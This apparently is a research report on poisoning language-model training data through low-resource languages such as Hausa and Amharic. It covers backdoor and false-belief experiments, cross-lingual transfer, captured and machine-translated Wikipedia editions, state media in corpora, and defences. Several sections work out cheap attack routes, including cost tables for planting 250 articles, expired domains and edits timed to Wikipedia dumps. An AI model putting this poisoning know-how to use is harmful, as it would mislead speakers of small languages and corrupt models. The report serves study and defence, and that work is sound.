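Under the first rule, an attacker needs as many poisoned pages in a small language as in a large one, and placing them may be harder. Amharic has about 100,000 pages in a crawl. If 3.4% of them accept comments, that is 3,400 pages, and about 330 would remain after losses like those in the English pipeline, excluding its language filter. An attacker who relied on comments would have to use about three quarters of those 330 pages to reach 250. Under the second rule, the attacker would need far fewer poisoned pages in a small language than in a large one.

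The evidence suggests that the success of a backdoor depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the corpus. Souly and colleagues varied the amount of clean text by a factor of more than 20, and it made little difference. This is to be expected, because a model learns to predict how a text continues, and the trigger never appears in clean text. All the text that follows the trigger is therefore the attacker's, however large the corpus. The model only needs enough examples to learn the pattern, so a backdoor in Hausa should take about as many documents as one in English.

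Upsampling could reduce the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs in a small language. If a developer repeats every Hausa document ten times, 25 poisoned documents produce 250 exposures. Ten copies of one text probably teach a model less than ten different texts, so the attacker would need more than 25 documents, but still fewer than in English. Souly and colleagues did not test repetition.

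Beliefs are different because the training data also contains truthful text that contradicts the poison. If a model is trained on many articles that name the winner of an election, some truthful and some false, and it predicts text well, it should give each name a probability close to that name's share of the articles. This is the theoretical case for the second rule, and it makes the worry about small languages reasonable.

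However, the experiments so far don't support this. Graf and colleagues reported their results by the poisoned share of the corpus, but each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so we can also calculate the amount of poison. The table pairs models that trained on similar amounts of poison but at shares that differ tenfold.

| Model size | Share poisoned | Poisoned tokens (approximate) | Shift before instruction tuning |
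|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | +9.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | +11.1 |
| 150 million | 0.01% | 600,000 | +16.0 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | +11.2 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | +18.6 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | +17.6 |

Similar amounts of poison gave broadly similar shifts, even though the poison's share of the training data was ten times lower for the larger model. At a constant share of 0.001%, the shift grew from +3.0 in the smallest model to +11.2 in the largest. The amount of poison therefore predicts the shift much better than its share does. The larger corpora presumably also held more honest text about Boeing and Airbus, roughly in proportion to their size, but that text did not dilute the effect much.

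This is suggestive but not conclusive. Larger models may learn more from each example, which could hide the effect of dilution. Little of the honest text about Citroën and Renault compares them on rural roads, so there may have been hardly any text to contradict the poison. Thousands of English articles, however, would contradict a false claim about an election result or a massacre. Holding the poison constant while varying the amount of honest text that contradicts it would settle the question, but neither Zhang et al. nor Graf et al. did this.

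Most likely both rules apply in sequence. A model has to see a claim often enough to learn it, and then the claim has to compete with whatever else the model has read. In the example, six Hausa articles would meet the second condition but probably fail the first. If the first condition takes a few hundred documents, an attacker would need about one-fortieth as many documents in Hausa as in English, a much smaller reduction than the share alone would suggest but still a large one. This advantage would exist only on topics with plenty of unpoisoned text in English and almost none in Hausa, not on topics that are obscure in every language.

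### Damage to a model's general quality

Count and share also matter for bad text that has no particular aim. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied how a model's predictions on clean text get worse as the poisoned share *ε* of its training data grows. In their training runs the relative increase in perplexity followed a power law:

Δ(*ε*) ≈ *Cε*^*a*

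They prove that if the training objective changes smoothly with *ε*, the exponent *a* should normally be 2, so half the poison does a quarter of the damage. But the exponents they measured were not whole numbers and varied with model size and training time.

To explain this, they analysed a simplified statistical model in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the information. A number *q* describes how quickly examples become rarer as they get more extreme. If the amount of data grows only in step with the number of things to learn, the exponent is *q*/(*q* + 2). If data is plentiful, it is 2 − 2/*q*. With *q* = 4, the exponents are 0.67 and 1.5, so cutting the poison to a tenth reduces the damage about fivefold when data is scarce and about thirtyfold when it is plentiful.

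A small language looks more like the first case, so a little bad text might do lasting harm there. But the theory describes a whole corpus, not one language within it, and it does not cover backdoors or beliefs. It is more useful for understanding mislabelled pages and broken text than propaganda.

### Backdoors that cross between languages

An attacker might also poison data in a small language to change a model's output in English. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Attacks on Multilingual Machine Translation*, tested this on translation systems that cover English, Indonesian, Malay, Javanese, Tagalog and Tamil. They poisoned only the training data for Malay-Javanese, the low-resource pair, and checked whether translations from Indonesian into English changed. They wanted the systems to mistranslate a chosen word, such as translating the word for tea as "coffee".

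They tried three kinds of poison. The results below are for systems trained from scratch.

| Poison in the Malay-Javanese data | Success in Malay-Javanese | Success in Indonesian-English | Poison that passed language identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words inserted at random | 18% | 14% | 76% |
| Words replaced | 40% | 13% | 99.9% |
| Indonesian-English sentence pairs | 27% | 20% | 51% |

The study's headline figure of 20% comes from the last row, where the attackers put Indonesian and English sentences into the Malay-Javanese data under the wrong label. The poisoned sentences were already in the target languages, so the attack relied on mislabelling. Of these experiments, it is the most similar to the English page filed under Dagbani, though it involved a different kind of system.

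The first two rows show real transfer, at 13% to 14%, but it probably depended on shared words. Malay and Indonesian both use "teh" for tea, and the planted word "coffee" was already English. Transfer is easy when the trigger and output look the same in both languages, but a Hausa sentence about a politician would share little with its English version except the name.

Backdoors spread between languages far more readily in an experiment on chat models. In *TuBA*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned BLOOM, an open multilingual model, on instructions and answers in 12 languages, with 5,000 examples in each. They poisoned a fifth of the examples in one or two languages so that a certain sentence made the model produce an expression of hatred. They then tested the other languages using translations of that sentence. Poisoning Portuguese and Vietnamese gave an average success rate of 71.3%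 across all 12 languages, and more than 98% in English, which they had not poisoned. When they fine-tuned GPT-4o, the average over 26 languages was 99%.

The result shows that a behaviour learned in one language can spread to others, even when the trigger is a different string of characters. It is weaker evidence about web text. The attacker needs access to the instruction data, which developers select much more carefully than web pages. None of the 12 languages is low-resource, and 1,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 is a very high proportion. Transfer was also weaker when the model had to produce a refusal in the user's own language, which is closer to what propaganda would require.

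The effects of poisoning can also stay mostly within the language or dialect that was poisoned. Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned two small Llama models on ordinary instructions mixed with a few prompts in African American English that had toxic, stereotyped answers. The models became more toxic when users wrote in that dialect but changed comparatively little when they wrote in standard English. The design encouraged this, since the clean examples taught the models to answer standard English normally. A pretraining corpus with plenty of clean English text and a few poisoned pages in a small language has a similar imbalance. If the effect carried over, a developer who tested only in English would miss it.

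### Facts that stay in one language

Propaganda mostly consists of claims, so it matters more whether facts cross between languages. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) measured this directly in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*. They invented 2,048 facts (for example, that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles) and wrote many paraphrases of each. They then trained bilingual models from scratch, setting each fact to appear 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language, and tested the models with multiple-choice questions in both languages.

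They fitted a straight line to the results:

accuracy in A = *α* + *β*_A × (exposures in A) + *β*_B × (exposures in B)

The ratio *β*_B/*β*_A compares the effect of an exposure in language B with that of an exposure in language A when the question is asked in language A. A ratio of 100% would mean that the language of the text makes no difference. The ratio is averaged over both directions.

| Languages | Model size | Value of an exposure in the other language |
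|---|---|---|
| English and Arabic | 360 million | 0.9% |
| English and Russian | 360 million | 1.9% |
| English and Arabic | 7 billion | 5.9% |

At 5.9%, a thousand articles in one language affect answers in another about as much as 59 articles written in that second language. Someone who wanted to change a model's English answers would therefore have far more effect by writing in English.

The cause seems to be largely how models represent words. The team trained models on two copies of English that were identical except for their tokens. No facts learned from one copy transferred to the other. When matching tokens shared half of their internal representation, the value of an exposure rose to 82.7%. Writing Arabic in Latin letters did not help, because the tokens then looked alike but did not mean the same thing.

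Hausa is usually written in Latin letters, and Hausa articles spell many names the same way English ones do. These names have the same tokens and meaning in both languages, so facts about a named person might transfer more easily between Hausa and English than between Arabic and English. The size of this effect is unknown.

Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, tested transfer in the opposite direction, from English to Persian. They took a small model trained on English and continued its training on Persian text, after removing every sentence that mentioned certain people, places or things. Any knowledge of these subjects in Persian therefore had to come from English. When the model had to pick the right answer from five similar options, most of its English knowledge did not transfer to Persian. It did best on globally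 famous subjects. On subjects from the Persian-speaking world, which are much rarer in English text, it did little better than guessing.

These findings imply that false claims in a small language such as Hausa should have little effect on a model's English answers. But true claims in English should also do little to correct its Hausa answers, especially about a local governor or a village that English sources rarely mention. A Hausa falsehood then competes mostly with honest Hausa text. There isn't much of that, so an attacker needs less false text to mislead Hausa speakers who use the model.

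Model size could change this. The value of an exposure in Arabic or English rose more than sixfold between the 360-million and the 7-billion-parameter model, and frontier models are much larger. Gaber and colleagues cite earlier work that found knowledge gaps between languages narrowing as models grew. They dispute that larger models solve the problem, because the two copies of English also stayed separate at 7 billion parameters. If knowledge transfers much better between languages in frontier models, false Hausa text could affect answers in English. But the far larger amount of English text would also affect answers in Hausa, and would probably outweigh the false text.

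Text in a small language can in principle affect English answers, though the evidence is much stronger for backdoors than for claims. No experiment here has shown this effect with web text in a truly low-resource language.

### Defences in languages that few developers read

Some defences depend on tools that small languages lack. A perplexity filter easily detects gibberish, but it needs a model trained on the language, and DCAD-2000 had no such model for most of its languages. Stop-word rules and language identification would still catch pages that are mostly gibberish.

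Wang and colleagues found that LASER, a program developers of translation systems often use to discard bad sentence pairs, works worse in small languages. LASER scores how closely two sentences match in meaning. In low-resource language pairs, inserting random words sometimes raised the score, and more than 90% of the poisoned sentence pairs passed. They did not see this increase in high-resource language pairs. This is rare direct evidence that a filter lets in more poison, and not just more noise, when the language is small.

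Zhang and colleagues argue that most filters would pass their belief-manipulation texts, which are clean, inoffensive English. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) showed more generally that training data can pass a safety screen and still misalign a model.

Some developers rewrite web text with a language model to improve it. When Graf and colleagues tested this, rewriting removed the gibberish and instruction-repeating poison, but about two thirds of the belief claims survived. Rewriting could even spread a claim. If a developer translated Hausa pages into English to make more training data, a false story in them would become ordinary English text, and the barrier between languages would no longer matter.

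Deleting a claim afterwards is also difficult. Oji and colleagues first removed only the Persian sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Einstein and physics, but the model could still learn the fact from the remaining text. A developer who finds a planted story in a Hausa corpus may have to remove everything from the story's source, not just the sentences that state it.

The more promising defences don't require anyone to understand the text, so they should work as well in Hausa as in English. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers strip out comments or filter them separately, give less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and compare successive crawls of a page to see what visitors have added. Site owners can help by requiring accounts and limiting how fast people post. WordPress runs 85% of the pages with comments that the team found, so a change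 to its default settings would reach most of them. None of these measures stops an attacker who publishes on their own website.

Developers could also measure the risk in their own models. Zhang and colleagues propose planting harmless backdoors in large training runs to see which ones survive, and the Gaperon team has since planted backdoors that make its models switch languages. A laboratory could plant a few hundred invented facts in Hausa text, varying how often each fact appears and how much other text contradicts it. It could then find out whether learning a fact depends on the number of planted documents or their share of the training data, whether the model repeats the facts in English, and whether later training removes them.

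## How much text fills a small language's web, and what it costs

Poisoning a small language is a practical threat only if the text is cheap to place, which is the fourth premise. The cost depends partly on how much text the language already has. Of the 1,868 language-script pairs in FineWeb2, only 203 have at least 10,000 documents, and Penedo and colleagues count 474 with more than 1,000. The table shows what share 250 added documents, enough for a simple backdoor in English, would make up in corpora of different sizes.

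| Corpus | Documents before | Share of the 250 added documents |
|---|---|---|
| Very small | 100 | 71% |
| Small | 1,000 | 20% |
| 203rd largest, roughly | 10,000 | 2.4% |
| Amharic | 428,373 | 0.06% |
| Swahili | 1,206,300 | 0.02% |
| Russian | 699,083,579 | 0.00004% |

Some of these corpora hold less text in their language than the counts suggest. FineWeb2 has 2.4 million documents labelled Moroccan Arabic, but if only 4.1% are labelled correctly, as in the native speakers' audit, about 97,000 actually are. Middle High German has not been spoken for about five centuries, yet its corpus is among the 80 largest by file size. Its 84,495 documents average about 6,000 words, against 560 for Amharic, and it seems unlikely that all of them are in Middle High German.

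FineWeb2 combines 96 crawls from 2013 to 2024, and a page could be included if it was online during just one of them. With monthly crawls, an attacker who leaves a page up for a year gets about a dozen chances.

### Bible sites and two blogs

Most FineWeb2 corpora consist mainly of pages from Bible and Wikipedia sites, with more from the Bible sites. Penedo and colleagues identified these sites by averaging each site's share across languages and labelling the most common ones by hand. Their list has 39 Bible sites, many of them run by Bible societies and churches, where outsiders can't publish. But two of the 39 are free blogs, one on WordPress and one on Blogspot. Their owners presumably just wanted to spread scripture, but the blogs show that a person with no budget can become a regular source of text for small languages.

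Bible text doesn't dilute false news, because the two cover different subjects. Suppose a language has 1,000 documents, nearly all of them Bible chapters, and an attacker adds 250 false articles about a coming election. The articles would make up 20% of the corpus but almost all of its text about the election. A model might still learn little from so few documents, but nothing else in the language would contradict them.

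### Upsampling as arithmetic

Developers who train one model on many languages often set each language's weight by a simple rule. If language *i* has *n*ᵢ documents, its share of the training mixture is

shareᵢ = *n*ᵢᵃ / (*n*₁ᵃ + *n*₂ᵃ + …)

where *a* is a number between 0 and 1. With *a* = 1, every language keeps its natural share, and with *a* = 0, all languages get the same share. Google's multilingual BERT used 0.7 in 2018, and the later models XLM-R and mT5 used 0.3. Frontier laboratories don't publish their mixtures, so the following example is arithmetic and not anyone's recipe.

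Take one language with 10,000 documents and another with a billion, and suppose that training lasts for about a billion documents in total.

| *a* | Small language's share of the mixture | Times the model sees each of its documents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.03% | 32 |
| 0.5 | 0.3% | 315 |
| 0.3 | 3.1% | 3,065 |

With *a* = 0.3, the small language's share grows about 3,000-fold. If its corpus contained 250 poisoned documents, the model would train on them about 750,000 times in all.

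A developer would have little reason to repeat a document 3,000 times, because the model would memorize it and learn little else from it. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) that up to four passes over the same text were nearly as good as new text, and that further passes soon added very little. Some developers therefore cap the number of passes. UniMax, a method Google researchers published in 2023, gives each language an equal share of the training text unless that would exceed the cap, and divides what is left among the other languages.

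With a cap of ten passes, the small language's documents in the example appear 100,000 times in total during training and make up 0.01% of the mixture instead of 3.1%. The 250 poisoned documents appear 2,500 times. So for very small languages, the cap matters far more than *a*, and it limits the attacker's gain to about tenfold.

Without a cap, the rule lets anyone who floods a language with text displace much of the text already there. If an attacker adds 10,000 documents to the existing 10,000, the language's share of the mixture rises only from 3.1% to 3.7%. Half of that share is now the attacker's, so the original documents fall from 3.1% of the mixture to 1.9%. In a mixture with natural shares, or one where the cap still applies after the flood, the added text would barely reduce how much the model trains on the original documents.

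### Wikipedia editions with few editors

Wikipedia is the only large source of small-language text that anybody can edit. It also has extra influence because developers often use it as their reference for high-quality text (Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2024, *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*). FineWeb2 takes most of its filter settings for a language from that language's Wikipedia, if one exists.

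In 2020 a Reddit user noticed that much of the Scots Wikipedia wasn't really in Scots. An American teenager who didn't speak the language had written more than 20,000 of its articles, mostly in English with altered spelling. The teenager apparently meant well, so this was noise rather than poisoning. Still, one volunteer with no budget had written a large part of the language's best-known reference work, and outsiders took years to notice. The edition now has about 34,000 articles and three administrators, the volunteers who can delete pages and block users.

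The takeover of the Croatian Wikipedia was deliberate. In a 2021 report for the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, an outside expert concluded that a group of administrators had controlled the edition from at least 2011 to 2020. They banned people who disagreed with them and rewrote history to suit Croatia's radical right. The article on Jasenovac, a Second World War concentration camp, called it a collection and labour camp and played down the number of victims. One administrator ran about eighty false accounts.

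Croatian is not a low-resource language by most standards. FineWeb2 has 6.2 million Croatian documents, and the Croatian Wikipedia has about 237,000 articles. But in 2014, fewer than two dozen people made more than a hundred edits a month on that Wikipedia, so a small organised group could dominate it.

A small number of editors can't be the whole explanation, because the Serbian, Bosnian and Serbo-Croatian editions apparently avoided the same fate. The Wikimedia report partly blamed a 2003 decision to create separate editions along national lines, which made nationalism more prominent in each. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023) argues that a fuller explanation must come from differences in how the editions governed themselves.

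A 2025 article in The Signpost, Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, criticizes the Wikimedia Foundation for taking more than a decade to get publicly involved, by which time administrators from other editions were already working on a solution. Many of the Croatian administrators had lost their positions by 2020, largely through volunteers' efforts.

A random sample would probably not have revealed the problem. In 2011, two years after the takeover began, by one account, Kubelka and Šoštarić had experts compare 250 Croatian Wikipedia articles with their counterparts in the national encyclopedia. The experts judged 91% of the Wikipedia articles neutral, against 98% of the encyclopedia's. Propaganda about the war and Serbs hardly changes an average that also includes articles on mathematics, geography and sport.

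### Machine translation in small Wikipedias

The Greenlandic Wikipedia failed because hardly anyone wrote for it. Wikimedia's Language Committee decided on 12 September 2025 to close it, and *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* reproduces the committee's reasons. Greenlandic has roughly 60,000 speakers, but only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades. Most articles were short or unintelligible. Machine translation, first from experimental programs and later from tools such as Google Translate, had often produced nonsense that the only active administrator had to find and delete. The committee considered such text a risk to the language.

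Greenlandic is an extreme case, but larger languages have the same problem. Jacob Judah reported in *MIT Technology Review* in September 2025 that volunteers on four African-language Wikipedias estimated, from impression rather than measurement, that 40% to 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. English Wikipedia has prohibited articles written by language models since March 2026, but each edition makes its own rules, and an edition with one active administrator can't enforce much.

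Older programs have also filled small Wikipedia editions with text. The edition in Low German, a minority language of northern Germany, grew from 27,342 articles in January 2018 to 85,467 in March 2021, while the number of administrators stayed at four, according to a 2021 study reviewed in The Signpost. Bots had written more than half of the articles in all but one of the minority-language editions studied. The reviewer adds that the study's publisher is reputed to be predatory, meaning it charges authors and checks little, but anyone could look up the article counts.

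Deduplication removes much of this older bot text. Tatariya and colleagues applied MinHash to the non-English Wikipedias and removed 28% of the articles, mostly from editions that bots had largely written. Editions with more bot articles tended to lose more (a correlation of 0.63). An earlier search for exact copies had already removed almost 60% of the Yorùbá edition's articles, because many consisted of the single word "Ìtokasí" ("Reference"). Small models trained on what was left of the Yorùbá edition classified news slightly better than models trained on all of it. Language models vary their wording much more than the older bots did, so MinHash would probably catch less of their text.

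Small editions are not always bad. Tatariya and colleagues sorted the editions into four tiers by how much text their basic cleaning removed, and 113 of the lowest-resourced languages were in the top tier, as was Hausa, while Arabic was in the second. But the cleaning removed only duplicates and characters from the wrong script, so it would have missed a Hausa article that was machine-translated from English or made up.

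### Administrators

*Fueling Volunteer Growth* (2026), a study of Wikipedia administrators, found that their numbers are stable or growing in most editions overall but falling in most of the larger ones. Although small editions have few administrators, the study locates the main risk in the large editions, whose content matters more to the rest of the world.

This weakens the argument that small Wikipedias are becoming easier targets, but it shows little about how easy they already are. An edition that goes from two administrators to three has 50% more administrators but still has nobody on duty most of the time. Counting administrators can also mislead, as in the Croatian case, where the administrators themselves were the problem.

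### Machine-made text on the rest of the web

Machine translation had filled much of the web in small languages before chatbots became popular. In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) studied 6.4 billion sentences that each had at least one translation elsewhere on the web, across 90 languages. About 57% of the sentences appeared in three or more languages. The more languages a sentence appeared in, the worse its translations were, which suggests that machines had produced them.

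The collection left out every sentence without a translation, so the 57% is not the machine-translated share of the whole web, though people sometimes quote it that way. Sentences in small languages tended to have versions in more languages than English sentences did, and the researchers concluded that machine translation makes up a large fraction of all web text in the smaller languages that translation programs cover. Much of it was short, simple text, apparently produced in English to earn advertising money and then translated in bulk.

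Newer measurements mostly cover large languages. Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) ran AI detectors on Wikipedia articles created in August 2024 and flagged more than 5% of the English ones, with lower shares in German, French and Italian. For smaller languages, the evidence is mostly single cases, such as the Slovak content farm, the bot-written Lombard stubs and the African editors' estimates. Detectors that work from word patterns also need training on plenty of human text, so they are likely to be least reliable in languages where machine-made text is most common.

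An attacker's text is harder to spot in a language where much of the legitimate web is clumsy machine translation. Clumsy translation is a reason to suspect an English news site, but filtering it out of such a language would remove much of the corpus, so developers will probably leave it in.

### The price of planting text

If each page an attacker publishes has a probability *p* of ending up in the training data, getting *n* documents in takes *n*/*p* attempts on average. The total cost is

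cost = *F* + *c* × *n*/*p*

where *c* is the cost of producing and placing one page, and *F* covers fixed expenses such as web domains and a fluent speaker to check the text. Graf and colleagues put *p* at 0.13% for comments on other people's English pages.

A language model can write that text cheaply. OpenAI's small model GPT-5 mini cost $2 per million output tokens when it came out in August 2025, and Google charged $20 per million characters for machine translation that year. At an assumed two tokens and six characters per word, which is plausible for a language such as Swahili or Hausa, a 600-word article costs about a quarter of a cent to generate or seven cents to translate. The table gives the cost of getting 250 articles into a corpus. The last row uses the 0.13% probability measured for English comments, and the other probabilities are assumptions.

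| Probability that a page gets in | Articles needed | Cost if a model writes them | Cost if a program translates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | $1 | $36 |
| 10% | 2,500 | $6 | $180 |
| 1% | 25,000 | $60 | $1,800 |
| 0.13% | 192,000 | $460 | $13,800 |

Discarded drafts and the hidden reasoning that some providers charge for could multiply the cost of using the model several times, but that cost would still be small. Hosting is also cheap. A domain name costs around $10 to $15 a year, and the Slovak content farm used free hosting.

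Getting the text crawled costs more. The attacker can post comments on pages that crawlers already visit, but in a language with as few pages as Amharic, the attacker soon runs out of them. The attacker can instead publish on a new website, where nobody moderates the text, but Common Crawl favours sites that other sites link to. For a new site, *p* is unknown, and it could be close to zero if no other site links there.

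Buying an expired domain is a way around this. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, used expired domains for a different attack. Some image datasets are only lists of web addresses, and each developer who uses one has to download the images separately. If a domain on the list has expired, anyone can buy it and supply different images. The researchers calculated that $60 would have been enough in 2022 to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, which has 400 million captioned images. That attack would not work on FineWeb2, which contains the text itself. However, a defunct Hausa news site may still have links from other sites, so a new owner would probably get more crawler visits than someone starting a new site.

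Carlini and colleagues also described an attack on Wikipedia. The Wikimedia Foundation regularly publishes copies of the encyclopedia for download. If an attacker edits an article just before it is copied, the false version stays in the download even if a volunteer corrects the live page minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia this way. Graf and colleagues object that Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, so poisoning it affects very little of the data. The objection is weaker for a language in which Wikipedia supplies much of the text. And if an edition has only one active administrator, a false article may well survive for months, so the attacker doesn't need to time the edit.

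### Who would pay for it

Companies and governments already pay to shape what people read in reference works and chatbots. The Signpost lists about a dozen Wikipedia editors linked to the Israeli firm Percepto who worked on at least sixty articles, some about Russian and Ukrainian oligarchs. In September 2025 the American firm Clock Tower X disclosed a $6 million contract to work for Israel through the advertising group Havas. Its filing under the US Foreign Agents Registration Act lists websites and content meant to influence how GPT models frame their answers. The contract also covers a large social media campaign, so the price of the chatbot work alone is unclear.

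Both examples mainly target English readers, which makes commercial sense. A company that sells cars or vaccines can win far more customers in English. Political clients mostly want to reach voters and officials in rich countries, and facts planted in a small language hardly affect a model's English answers.

Governments and parties that want to influence speakers of a particular language have a better reason to write in it. Their best targets are languages with many speakers and little text. The number of native speakers per FineWeb2 document is a crude measure of how large an audience each competing document has.

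| Language | Native speakers | FineWeb2 documents | Speakers per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 35 million | 0.43 million | 82 |
| Gujarati | 65 million | 2.1 million | 31 |
| Russian | about 150 million | 699 million | 0.2 |
| Icelandic | under 0.5 million | 3.0 million | under 0.2 |

By this measure Icelandic is no more attractive a target than Russian, although its corpus is more than 200 times smaller. The smallest corpora, where 250 documents would be most of the text, mostly belong to languages with few speakers, many of whom would use a chatbot in a larger language. Amharic and Hausa are more plausible targets. The measure ignores how many people use chatbots in each language, which matters at least as much, but the laboratories don't publish those figures.

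Even there, an attacker has good reasons to spend the money elsewhere. The text may never get into the training data, and if it does, the next model may come out after the election the text was meant to influence. The attacker can test the finished chatbot but can't easily tell whether an answer came from the planted text, and so has little to show a client. A radio advertisement in Hausa reaches people the same day, and so does a page that a chatbot finds through web search, since the page doesn't have to go through a training run first.

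The low price of text weakens these objections somewhat. An organisation that already publishes propaganda in English can add Hausa and Amharic versions for a few dollars, so they may be worth adding even if it expects little effect. The Pravda network, which publishes in dozens of languages, may be an example. A campaign that starts from nothing and aims only at Hausa training data is much harder to justify.

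### What it costs to defend one more language

The computing needed for defence is also cheap in small languages. Having a current language model read one document costs 0.05 to 0.34 cents at the prices Šuppa and colleagues gave for Slovak. At those prices, reading all of FineWeb2's Amharic would cost about $200 to $1,500, or somewhat more because tokenizers split Amharic words into more pieces.

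About nine tenths of the language-script pairs in the dataset (1,665) have fewer than 10,000 documents each, and together they contain fewer than 17 million. At the same prices, a model could read all of these documents for at most $57,000, a trivial sum for a frontier laboratory. Reading the Russian corpus alone would cost at least $300,000.

The attacker has no great advantage in computing costs. The main difficulty for developers is that many models process these languages poorly, and a model can't recognise a false story about a district governor if it wasn't trained on any true ones. Developers need people who know both the language and the place for every one of these languages, while an attacker needs them for only one.

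Open projects rely largely on volunteers for this. Penedo and colleagues thank three people for labelling documents in their precision audit, nine for inspecting text in their native languages, and the contributors to a community annotation project. A laboratory could hire fluent readers instead. At two minutes per document and $20 an hour, reading a corpus of 10,000 documents in full would take 333 hours and cost about $6,700. That is far more than the attacker's 250 articles cost, but less than many companies spend on a single advertisement.

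## State-controlled media in training data

The easiest propaganda to get into a training corpus is text that a government has already published for other reasons. State newspapers and broadcasters write for citizens and foreign audiences, and crawlers collect their pages along with other web text. These outlets don't depend on subscription revenue, so their articles are often free to read. Censorship also keeps critical text off the web, so crawlers find less of it.

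Waight, Yang and colleagues argue in *State media control influences large language models* (2026) that state-coordinated media in training data already affects what commercial chatbots say. State-coordinated media is news text that a government has scripted or selected. The mechanism resembles poisoning but doesn't require intent, and the researchers believe the influence so far has been unintentional.

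Independent publishers add to the imbalance by blocking crawlers. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb and FineWeb2 for pages from state media, which they define to include both government-controlled outlets and independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. In English, controlled outlets supplied 39% of these pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Most of the recent jump came from independent outlets opting out of crawls. If outlets are classified as controlled using ratings from 2022 instead of 2025, the share rises from 33% to 82%. State media of both kinds made up only 0.19% of English pages in 2025, so a model has plenty of other English text to learn from.

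### Official wording in a Chinese corpus

Waight and colleagues chose China for their detailed case study because its government controls the press tightly and in ways that researchers can trace. They collected about 530,000 newspaper articles that an earlier study had identified as government-scripted, and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of President Xi Jinping. They searched the Chinese part of the open corpus CulturaX for wording from these articles.

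Two documents counted as a match if the cosine similarity of their five-word runs was at least 0.2. If no run occurs twice in the same document, this is

similarity = *k* / √(*mn*)

where *m* and *n* are the numbers of runs in the two documents and *k* is the number they share. For example, a scripted article with 500 runs would match a web page with 2,000 if they had 200 in common. Two research assistants checked pairs just above the threshold and judged 86% and 95% of them to involve copying, either from one another or from a common source.

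Over 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese corpus. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3.3% to 24% depending on the keyword. Pages about football and the weather matched at about the same rate as the corpus overall.

These matches outnumber Chinese Wikipedia pages 12 to 1 when the researchers match Wikipedia by its text as well. This is a fairer figure than the study's best-known ratio, 41 to 1, which counts only pages from Wikipedia itself. Deduplication may have removed some of those pages and kept copies of them on other sites.

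Only 12.2% of the matched documents came from known government or news sites. The ten sites with the most matches included those of a biotech company and a machinery manufacturer. Most matched pages contained a passage from a scripted article, or standard official phrases, alongside other text, rather than a full reprint. A developer who blocked every known government and news site would therefore have removed about an eighth of the matches, though the researchers may have missed some official sites. Deduplication had not removed the matched pages either, probably for the same reason that it misses comments planted on different pages.

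The same finding limits what the 1.64% means. The figure measures the spread of official wording, so it could include a critical article that quotes a party resolution at length.

### Signs that commercial models learned it

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues used a memorization probe, which checks whether a model can continue a text from its opening words. They picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of state-coordinated media and 1,000 typical of other Chinese web text, then gave the model the first ten words of each. They counted a continuation as memorized if fewer than four character edits per ten characters would turn it into the original.

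Five GPT and Claude models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, at least as high a rate as for the ordinary web phrases, even though the state phrases were harder to predict. In a sample of Chinese web text, 6% of the state openings had only one continuation, compared with 44% of the ordinary openings. A stricter threshold roughly halved the rate at which the models completed state phrases.

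The probe is good evidence that the models trained on official wording. It doesn't show how much they trained on, because the researchers deliberately chose phrases that many documents repeat. It also doesn't show whether the wording came from a party newspaper or the machinery manufacturer's website. When the team repeated the test on newer models in 2026, memorization rates were much higher, as one would expect of larger models.

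### Adding state news to a model

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese. They made three versions, each trained on a different kind of Chinese text:

- news that the government had scripted
- other news from state-controlled papers, matched to the scripted news by topic, year and length
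- general web pages from CulturaX, without any that resembled state-coordinated media.

They then trained every version on the same mostly English instructions and asked each one 144 questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's answer. A score of 50% would mean no change.

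After training on 6,400 examples of scripted news, the new model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. Each example had at most 512 tokens, so the training used at most about 3.3 million tokens. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but less so. After 64,000 examples, the model trained on scripted news answered that China is not an autocracy, while the one trained on general web pages answered that it is. The effect was strongest for questions in Chinese. A repeat with Llama 3.1 gave similar results.

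One of the journal's reviewers objected that the experiment is nothing like commercial training, where propaganda is a small part of the Chinese text and is mixed with neutral and critical pages. Waight and colleagues replied that the share is not small on sensitive topics, but agreed that the experiment shows only a plausible mechanism. The state news also came near the end of the model's training, when text tends to have more influence. The team updated the model with LoRA, which saves compute by training a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

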